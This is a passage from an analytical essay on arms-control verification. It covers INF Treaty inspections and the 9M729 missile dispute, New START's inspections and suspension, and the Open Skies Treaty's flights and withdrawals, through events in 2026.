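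The Clinton administration had proposed amending the treaty to allow a small defence based in Alaska. Russia refused, fearing that the system could grow large enough to weaken Russia's deterrent. Regular inspections might have eased that fear by giving Russia earlier warning of any expansion, and an amended treaty might have survived. But Russian inspectors in Alaska could only have counted the interceptors already there, and Moscow was worried about how many a later president might add.

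## The INF Treaty: what happened after a violation was detected?

The INF Treaty was the first American-Soviet arms treaty with intrusive inspections, and it had no expiry date. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence had been watching the missile for about a decade. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, a few years before work on the missile probably began, so continuing them might conceivably have saved it.

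### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

In March 1987, after asking for on-site inspection for more than 30 years, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place. The Soviets accepted, which surprised the Americans. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks, reports that in April Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz even more extensive inspections than the United States was ready for.

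The United States had pressed hardest for inspection, but the trade-off between transparency and security changed its position once officials had to consider Soviet inspectors arriving at secret American sites. In August Reagan approved a narrower proposal, which gave up continuous inspection of Soviet production, assembly and maintenance plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspected sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy opposed such visits wherever inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to visits near their own sensitive bases.

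A second reason was that the Soviet Union had agreed in July to give up these missiles worldwide, not just in Europe. A global ban would also eliminate the plants and bases that supported the missiles, which would make a secret force harder to keep.

Paul Nitze, whose definition of effective verification dates from these talks, defended the compromise in a December 1987 speech, preserved with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only anytime, anywhere inspection offered any hope of ruling that out, he said, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. But he argued that Moscow could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so they would not amount to a useful force.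 His argument was sound for old missiles in storage, but for a new missile it depended on whether the United States could tell a forbidden test from a permitted one.

### Counting and destroying the missiles

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations, then updated it every six months. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history, describes the ten-person teams that began checking these lists in July 1988. The Americans had 133 sites to inspect in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams went to 31 sites in the United States and five western European countries.

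Inspectors then watched the other side destroy the weapons. In August 1988 a team went to Kapustin Yar, a test range east of Volgograd, for the first destruction of a Soviet missile there. As Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, recalled, the hosts opened both ends of the canister so that his inspectors could measure the missile and satisfy themselves that it was an SS-20, the three-warhead missile that had most alarmed western Europe. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001):

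| Destroyed by May 1991 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles with ranges of 1,000–5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Missiles with ranges of 500–1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| All missiles | 1,846 | 846 |
| Launchers | 825 | 289 |

The treaty did not require anyone to destroy the nuclear warheads. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them, and the owners only had to remove them before destroying the missiles.

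Afterwards, inspectors could return to former missile sites at short notice to check that no missiles had come back. Each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

Published totals for all types of inspection differ. The American ambassador Steven Steiner counted 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties, in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's fact sheet lists 851 by the United States, which is probably a mistake because it is the sum of Steiner's two figures. A Russian general gave totals of 770 American inspections and 440 Russian ones, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001).

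### At the factory gates

The inspectors at Votkinsk were most concerned about the banned SS-20 missile, which resembled the permitted SS-25 and travelled in a similar canister and railcar. One reliable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors at the plant, who watched its exits around the clock but could not go inside.

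According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, inspectors measured and weighed any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. They could then pass it through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. Because the plant did not know which missile they would choose, it could not send out an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister without risking detection.

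The United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors watch the plant at Magna that had made rocket motors for its Pershing II missiles. They checked vehicles carrying missile stages or any cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter.

CargoScan was not ready when the treaty came into force. On 1 March 1990 Soviet officials refused to let a railcar be scanned because they had not yet approved the machine. Americans guarded the railcar for eight days, until the Soviets moved it and two others out unscanned on the same day. The Soviets did let the Americans open the first missile's canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and the machine was working under revised procedures by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

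Tim Fist reported the claim that the scanner was the key thing that made the treaty possible. This history counts against that claim, because the two governments had been carrying out the treaty for 21 months without the scanner. The promise of a scanner may still have helped the negotiators agree.

### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

The ban on the missiles was permanent, but inspection rights lasted for 13 years and ended at midnight on 31 May 2001. Each side then had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. Americans stayed at the Votkinsk gate, but only to monitor long-range missiles under START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

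The negotiators designed the inspections to make sure that both sides destroyed their 1980s missiles and did not bring them back. Thirteen years of inspections was more than enough for that task. The arrangement did not provide for a new missile if the two sides disagreed about whether it was banned.

### A missile tested in two ways

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing from November 2018, gives the fullest official account of the 9M729 missile. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so each side could test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

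Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a truck. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that the two kinds of launcher had fired the same missile, and Russia apparently insisted that they had not. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this partly explains why the Obama administration had not published a "smoking gun".

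Coats did not reveal how American intelligence made the connection. The chronology below combines his account with the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*:

| Year | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Probably begins secret development | |
| 2008 | Begins flight tests at about this time | Sees activity that raises concern, according to press reports |
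| 2011 | | Begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | Denies any violation | Raises the matter privately with Moscow |
| 2014 | Repeats its denial | Accuses Russia publicly in July |
| 2015 | Has completed its flight tests | Repeats the accusation |
| 2016 | Reportedly deploys the missile in December | Calls a meeting of the treaty's commission, held in November |
| 2017 | Admits that the missile exists but denies its range | Names the missile and announces countermeasures |
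| 2018 | Has several battalions in the field | Announces in October that it will withdraw |
| 2019 | Displays the canister in January | Gives notice in February and leaves on 2 August |

### Denials and counter-charges

Russia consistently denied ever testing a ground-launched missile to a banned range, and it complained that the United States had offered no proof. The complaint had some basis, because the United States did not formally name the missile until late 2017 and did not publicly describe the violation until a year later. But in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf (2019) think it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. The treaty's commission for such disputes first discussed the case more than two years after the public accusation.

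Russia made three accusations of its own. The United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests, flew armed drones, which Russia regarded as cruise missiles, and had installed the Navy's Mk-41 launcher on land at a missile defence site in Romania. On ships the Mk-41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia argued that the Romanian site could fire them too. The United States said that all three programmes were legal. Russia had raised the complaints about target missiles and drones by 2001, so it did not invent those two to distract from the 9M729.

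The two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that its range did not violate the treaty, if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but NATO governments stayed away. Russian officers said the 9M729 was longer than the 9M728, an older legal missile, only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms-control official, had already said an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

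### Would inspectors have made a difference?

More years of the same inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729. Inspectors made short-notice visits to former bases and depots for the old missiles, and the only Russian factory whose gate they watched assembled ballistic missiles. The 9M729 is a cruise missile, developed by the Novator design bureau. Inspectors also had no right to follow the test flights of new missiles. Russia says that it test-fired a 9M729 at the Kapustin Yar range in September 2017 and that the missile flew less than 480 kilometres. An inspector who visited the range on another day might have seen a launcher but could not have learned how far its missiles flew.

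The United States found the missile anyway, but it did not want to publish its evidence. Podvig and Woolf write that, by all indications, it had convincing proof that both kinds of launcher had fired the same missile, but it showed this proof only to some NATO allies. Coats believed that Russia was asking for details to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. Coe and Vaynman mention research on this "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that reveals its evidence of cheating may find it harder to detect cheating the next time.

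The best argument that inspections could have helped is that their findings are easier to share, because both sides already know how the inspectors obtained them. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, three members of Congress visited the radar, and nobody could deny where it stood or which way it faced. The two governments never agreed on such basic facts about the 9M729. They might have settled some of them if they had had the right to examine new cruise missiles, measure their fuel tanks and receive data from their test flights. The INF Treaty had no such procedure, and Podvig and Woolf add that it defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely.

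Even then, the governments would have had to want a settlement. In 1987 they had a similar disagreement over the SS-23, a new Soviet missile that Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev wanted the treaty enough to destroy all 239 anyway, so no inspector had to determine the missile's true range.

The two sides were willing to bend the rules in a dispute over START I, which prohibited Russia from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to differ visibly from the old one, but the RS-24 did not. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia could distinguish it by attaching a red-painted box to its canister. Podvig and Woolf point out that the change let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads and that the United States could have called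 it a violation. By contrast, Defense Secretary James Mattis told senators in early 2017 that the 9M729 would give Russia no "significant military advantage". The military stakes therefore can't explain why the two governments settled the RS-24 dispute but let the INF Treaty collapse.

### A slow response, China and a missile Russia wanted

The American response supports Iklé's argument that detection alone does not deter a violator. For several years the United States complained, held meetings and considered its options. The Trump administration did not announce economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile, or research on an American equivalent, until December 2017. Congress authorised $58 million for countermeasures. By then, Russia had reportedly been deploying the missile for a year.

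The compliance condition assumes a response within a year, and a longer delay changes the result greatly. Suppose that detection and response are both certain, with δ = 0.9, g = 3 and b = 1 as before. If the treaty ends after one year of cheating, the violator gains 3 and loses 9. If it ends after ten years, the violator gains 3 a year, worth about 19.5 at the start, and loses the treaty's benefits only from the eleventh year on, a loss worth about 3.5 at the start. Russia's actual gain was probably smaller, because it had none of the missiles deployed for most of the decade between the first tests and the American withdrawal.

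A faster penalty might not have worked either. The Obama administration apparently required Russia to admit the violation, even if only as an accident, and commit to correcting it, which Moscow would not do. The Krasnoyarsk dispute had ended differently because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons and the Americans could withhold it. After 2014, Russia's leaders said they were unwilling to hold substantive arms-control talks with Obama, so he had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

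Russia also seems to have wanted the missile for its own sake. In Coats's assessment, it sought precise weapons that could strike military and economic targets across Europe and help it coerce NATO's members. He judged that Russia preferred cheating to leaving the treaty because it hoped "to keep the United States constrained" while it built the missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a State Department compliance report that refers to earlier Russian "anti-INF" overtures. These statements come from the United States, which accused Russia of the violation, but Podvig and Woolf also note that Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty. Vladimir Putin said in December 2018 that Russia did not agree with destroying the treaty.

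When Donald Trump announced the US withdrawal on 20 October 2018, he cited China's absence from the treaty as well as Russia's violation. China could build missiles that the treaty banned the United States from having, and Trump said that America would have to develop them too. In the model, China's build-up lowered *b*, the treaty's benefit to the United States, regardless of what Russia did.

The order of events suggests that the United States had reasons for withdrawing beyond punishing Russia for cheating. Less than a year before Trump announced the withdrawal, his administration had said that it supported the treaty and wanted Russia back in compliance. He made the announcement before Coats explained the violation in public and before Secretary of State Mike Pompeo formally declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019, the United States suspended its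 obligations because of the breach and, at the same time, gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

Russia's violation probably had its greatest effect on the treaty's defenders. The Obama administration wanted arms control, but some of its officials recognised that no new agreement would win enough support at home while the dispute continued. Podvig and Woolf write that by 2018 neither government was in a position to defend the treaty. Trump might have left because of China alone, since an earlier American president had abandoned the ABM Treaty while Russia was keeping it. But leaving the INF Treaty would have been much harder to justify to NATO without the 9M729.

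### Missiles since 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher was a Mk-41, though the Pentagon said the installation in Romania was a different system. Putin meanwhile proposed a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. In October 2020 he also offered mutual inspections, to confirm that Russian bases in Kaliningrad had no 9M729s and to check the American launch sites in Europe. NATO did not accept the moratorium, because it held that Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

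In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, to the northern Philippines. That July, the United States and Germany announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and gave the American deployments in Europe and Asia as the reason.

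In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine, and another senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August. One reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres, over twice as far as in the September 2017 test. Russia described that test as a flight at maximum range, but it may have improved the missile since then. In December 2025 Russia said that Oreshnik missiles had gone on duty in Belarus, and in January 2026 it fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region, near Ukraine's border with Poland.

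## New START and Open Skies: can inspection survive a break in relations?

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's nuclear bases after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and while the INF Treaty was collapsing. The visits stopped only in 2020, because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. By then both countries had also left the Open Skies Treaty, which limited no weapons and only let its members observe one another from the air.

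### What New START let each side see

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping many spare launchers that it could quickly bring into service. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the warhead cap left out most of the weapons stored for bombers. The Federation estimates that the United States has up to 800 such weapons.

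Twice a year each government told the other how many warheads it had deployed, in total and at each missile and submarine base. Between these reports it sent notifications about events such as missile tests and the movement of weapons. State Department slides list 43 kinds. By early 2020 the two sides had exchanged 19,852 notifications, or about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them in its first nine years, and the last few presumably took place at the start of the tenth. Both sides therefore used nearly every inspection they were allowed, including in the years after Russia annexed Crimea.

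Inspectors picked one missile at a base, counted its re-entry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on the way back through the atmosphere), and compared the number with the host's declaration for that missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the cones to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them. This kind of inspection reveals little beyond the number, so it poses little risk to the host's security.

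Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it can still deter. Suppose a country has 500 missiles, the inspectors are equally likely to choose any of them, and the host has no time to remove extra warheads before they arrive. The chance of catching it then depends on how widely it cheats:

| Missiles carrying an undeclared warhead | Chance that ten inspections find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 per cent |
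| 50 | 65 per cent |
| 100 | 89 per cent |

A careful cheater would concentrate its extra warheads on a few missiles. If it put five on each of 20 missiles, it would still have 100 extra warheads, but inspectors would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding any in a given year, and about a 70 per cent chance over three years. The inspections were therefore likely to catch a large violation that lasted. They were likely to miss a small one, but Nitze's standard of effective verification allows for that.

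### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

When the two governments paused inspections in 2020, they also stopped meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they settled questions about how to carry out the treaty. The reports and notifications continued.

New START was due to expire in February 2021. In late 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused. Two weeks after his inauguration, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years, although there had been no inspections for months.

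The data exchange continued for about a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's declaration of its forces as of 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion began, listed 1,474 deployed warheads, 526 deployed missiles and bombers, and 761 launchers in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022. In August Russia blocked visits to its bases, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. In February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and on the 28th Russia notified Washington and stopped sending data.

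The United States responded much faster than it had in the INF dispute. It withheld its own data update for 1 March, and two weeks later it told Moscow that the suspension had no legal validity. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications. It also withheld data from missile tests and closed its bases to Russian inspectors, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* reports. Washington called these steps lawful countermeasures, which in international law are acts that would be breaches if they did not respond to a breach by the other side. As the injured party, the United States suspended part of the agreement and kept the rest, a method Bowie would have recognised.

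Withholding American reports and notifications did not bring Russia back into compliance, and Russia made no effort to get them back. The response was certain and fairly prompt, but Russia had already decided that it could do without the information. The United States could have threatened the heavier penalty of leaving the treaty, but leaving would also have freed Russia from limits that the United States still wanted.

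Protecting secrets was probably not Russia's main reason for stopping inspections. The war gave it some reason to worry, because the United States was arming Ukraine and an American team at a missile base would have seen how Russia guarded it. But a government worried mainly about inspectors would have asked for narrower inspections and kept sending reports and notifications, which let no foreigner onto a base. Russia stopped those too, and its conditions for returning had nothing to do with where inspectors could go. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms-control talks.

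The pandemic probably made the break easier. Inspections were already paused, so Russia only had to leave that temporary arrangement in place. It never had to expel an inspector or close a base that had been open the week before.

### The limits outlasted the inspections

Russia said it would keep to the treaty's three central limits during the suspension. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the fullest American judgment on whether it did. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at its last declaration, in the autumn of 2022, and was probably still close for much of 2024. The department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

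The department called this a serious compliance concern but concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. Verification was still effective by Nitze's standard, even though the United States could no longer certify that Russia was complying.

American officials reached this judgment using only satellites and other intelligence, which apparently let them rule out an excess of several hundred warheads but not one of a few dozen. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number, but thought they would still have been "uniquely valuable". It also thought the risk of an inspection had helped to deter Russia from declaring false numbers.

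The parts of the treaty ended at different times:

| Part of the treaty | Started | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 2011 | 2020 | Joint pause, then Russia's refusal to resume |
| Reports and notifications | 2011 | 2023 | Russia stopped in February, the United States by June |
| Obligation to be within the limits | February 2018 | February 2026 | Expired with the treaty |
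| Legal force | February 2011 | February 2026 | Reached the end of its extended term |

The parties had seven years to bring their forces down to the limits, so the limits bound them for eight years, beginning on the start date in the third row. Inspectors were at work for only the first two of those years. For the next three, the two governments relied on declarations and intelligence, and for the last three on intelligence alone.

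Russia stayed at or near New START's limits even when nobody could count its warheads, because it had little to gain from exceeding them. Both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would go above the treaty's numbers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Any large Russian increase would also have invited an American one, and the United States had hundreds of spare warheads it could put on existing missiles. Fairly good intelligence seems to have been enough to sustain Schelling's reciprocity, as it had been for several years under the unratified SALT II.

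This is weaker evidence against inspection than it looks, because three years is a short time and the American estimates started from detailed knowledge that inspectors and data exchanges had helped build over the previous decade. The uncertainty in those estimates would probably have grown with each year and each new type of missile.

### Putin's offer and the argument about China

New START allowed only one extension, which had already been used, so the treaty would have expired on 5 February 2026 even with full inspections and without either side withdrawing. The question is why nothing replaced it.

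In 2023 the United States offered to discuss a successor "without preconditions", and Russia reportedly declined. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not formally accept it. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, it expired, and "we'll just do a better agreement". He wanted China to be part of it, according to NTI. After the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

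American officials argue that New START, a treaty with Russia alone, lost value because of China's nuclear build-up, however well Russia complied. China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020. The Pentagon puts it in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. The worry began before Trump returned to office. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, an official on Biden's National Security Council, warned that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years, though Biden's nuclear strategy of that year did not order an increase.

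The argument explains why Washington did not want the same limits for another ten or fifteen years, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse one more year. China's whole stockpile is still less than half of what New START let the United States deploy. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines, which could in theory carry more. But the submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months, and some of the work on land would take several years. A one-year pause would therefore have delayed little that the Pentagon could have finished in that time.

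Russia could also add warheads, perhaps 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Rose Gottemoeller told the Armed Services Committee that Russia could quickly outpace the United States if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began to expand its own force, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

The lack of inspections does not appear to have been the main obstacle to accepting Putin's offer. Trump's remarks were about China and a better deal, and the United States did not offer to keep the limits if inspectors returned, which would have been the obvious reply if inspections had been the main concern. A sceptic could still argue that the offer was worth little without them. In 2023, some Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension naive, arguing that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S.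 security".

It is unclear whether the United States and Russia informally agreed to keep New START's limits after the treaty expired. A handshake deal was reported in the week of the expiry, but it may never have taken effect. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, later said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to keep the limits, according to *State Department Official*, an Antiwar.com report. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would keep to them as long as Washington did.

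### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for it and did not mention limits or verification. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

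China, which has long refused three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller, gave one hint of movement. Xiaodon Liang noted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, so they may have made the demand in private. Kimball was unimpressed by the promise of dialogue. The three countries have held a formal dialogue with France and Britain since 2010, and it has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

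The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). In Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026), he allowed that the meeting could become a starting point but saw no reason to think talks would begin soon.

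This appears to contradict what Moscow had said a month earlier. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of any treaty extremely dangerous and urged an early start to talks because they would take so long, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Песков* (2026). Ryabkov had given a reason for the difference before New START expired, saying that Russia wanted far-reaching changes in American policy towards it as a whole and would not let Washington separate nuclear weapons from the other disputes. China takes a similar position, and in 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

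During the Cold War the superpowers usually tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes, although the Senate's treatment of SALT II shows that they did not always succeed. If Russia now makes arms control depend on its overall relationship with the United States, inspections will stop whenever that relationship breaks down, which is also when each side most wants to know what the other is doing.

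### How Open Skies works

The Open Skies Treaty limited no weapons, so it is a cleaner test of what inspection can do alone. Its members signed it in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002.

Each member must accept a set number of flights a year and may make a set number over others. The treaty's consultative commission in Vienna allocates the flights each may make. For 2020 the United States had 21 and Russia seven, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*. The observing state gives short notice, can ask to fly over any part of the observed country, and must normally finish within 96 hours of arriving.

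The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* lists four types of sensor that the aircraft may carry: still cameras, video cameras, infra-red scanners and a sideways-looking radar. The treaty limits how much detail each can record. For the cameras, the limit is about 30 centimetres on the ground, enough to tell a tank from a truck. A member must demonstrate any new sensor to the others and get their unanimous consent before using it.

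The observed state receives a copy of everything the aircraft records, and any other member can buy one. This sharing and the limits on sensors keep the security risk low, because the host knows exactly what its visitors have seen. Sharing also means that nobody has to protect a secret source, as the United States did in the INF dispute.

Open Skies members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and the end of 2020, according to SIPRI's yearbook for 2021. They argued about the rules throughout, and their commission usually settled the arguments. In 2018 the United States refused to approve a new Russian digital camera, which held up that year's flights. It reversed its decision late in the year, and flights resumed in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

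### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

Two disputes proved harder. The first concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. From 2014 Russia limited observation aircraft to a total of 500 kilometres over the territory per mission. An aircraft could no longer cover all of Kaliningrad in one visit, although, as the Heritage Foundation points out, the rule did not close any particular spot. The United States said that the treaty provided for no such limit. Russia replied that it had introduced the limit properly and that the flights still allowed effective observation, according to the Code and Dagger blog post *How the US Says Russia Is Cheating in the 'Open Skies'*.

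The second dispute was about Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of a country that is not a member. Russia recognises the two regions as independent countries, so from 2010 it kept observers ten kilometres back from its border with them. Almost every other government regards them as part of Georgia, which is a member, so in their view the rule does not apply.

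The Kaliningrad dispute was about observation, and the parties could have compromised on the number of kilometres. The Georgian dispute was about sovereignty, which no camera or flight plan could have settled. If the United States had accepted the ten-kilometre strip, it would have come close to recognising Abkhazia as a country.

Observers also had the least access where they most wanted it, near the war in eastern Ukraine. In June 2015 Gottemoeller, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that American aircraft had been unable to fly near the Russia-Ukraine border, on either side, since an airliner was shot down there the year before (*Broken Treaties Closing Skies*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

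In 2017 the two countries began to retaliate. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation over Kaliningrad and restricted Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. Russia then cut the number of airbases that American observers could use (Bloomberg 2017). Bowie had recommended this sort of measured response, but here too it failed to restore the original terms, and it left both sides able to observe less.

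### Two withdrawals

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty and left six months later, citing repeated Russian violations, according to Janes. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that critics said Russia's restrictions on flights did not defeat the treaty's purpose and that diplomats could have resolved them. The critics had a good case on the first point, because the United States could still photograph nearly all of Russia and the 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad was more a nuisance than a repudiation of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation, usually sceptical of arms treaties, had advised staying in for the time being.

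Russia's departure from Open Skies followed from the American one. Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. This made the treaty less valuable to Russia, whether or not anyone was cheating. Moscow asked the remaining members to guarantee not to share the pictures, and when it did not get the guarantee, it left in December 2021.

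The 32 remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty still send aircraft over one another and meet in Vienna. All but a few belong to NATO. The flights give them practice, contact between their air forces, and pictures of countries that most of them have no reason to fear. Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least fits the treaty today better than New START.

### Had satellites made the flights unnecessary?

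The United States may have left Open Skies because the flights no longer gave it much new information. When members signed the treaty, only a few governments had good satellite images. By 2020 commercial satellites could photograph objects about as small as the treaty's cameras were allowed to record, and anybody with the money could buy the images. The best American spy satellites were sharper still. The United States was flying old aircraft at some expense to collect images it could largely get elsewhere. If so, we can infer little about trust from the withdrawal.

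The argument soon gained some support in the winter of 2021–22, when newspapers around the world printed commercial satellite pictures of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Taking those pictures required neither a treaty nor Russia's consent.

The flights offered some things that satellites do not. An aircraft can fly below clouds, and its crew can choose the time and route, whereas a satellite follows an orbit that the other side can predict. Officers from the observed state are on board, so that state cannot easily dismiss the pictures as forgeries. Smaller members had a right to make their own observations instead of relying on what a larger ally chose to show them. Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control specialists, argued in an issue brief that the treaty had given its members much-needed transparency for almost twenty years.

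These advantages mattered more to Poland or Lithuania than to the United States, which could leave without losing much intelligence. Satellites therefore better explain why Washington thought it could do without the treaty than why the treaty was in trouble. American officials complained about Russian restrictions for years while satellites were improving, and they are unlikely to have fought so hard over access to Kaliningrad if the pictures from the flights had been worthless. Russia also had satellites, but it stayed in the treaty until after the United States had left.

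Some specialists now want to base verification on satellites. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed "cooperative technical means", under which countries would use their own or commercial satellites to count one another's launchers and track their bombers. Verification would then work roughly as it did under SALT, but with better cameras. It could survive a political break more easily than inspections do, because no country would have to admit inspectors. But satellites could not count the cones on a missile as inspectors did, so a treaty that relied on them would probably have to limit launchers and leave the number of warheads largely to trust or other intelligence.

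### Did being observed create trust?

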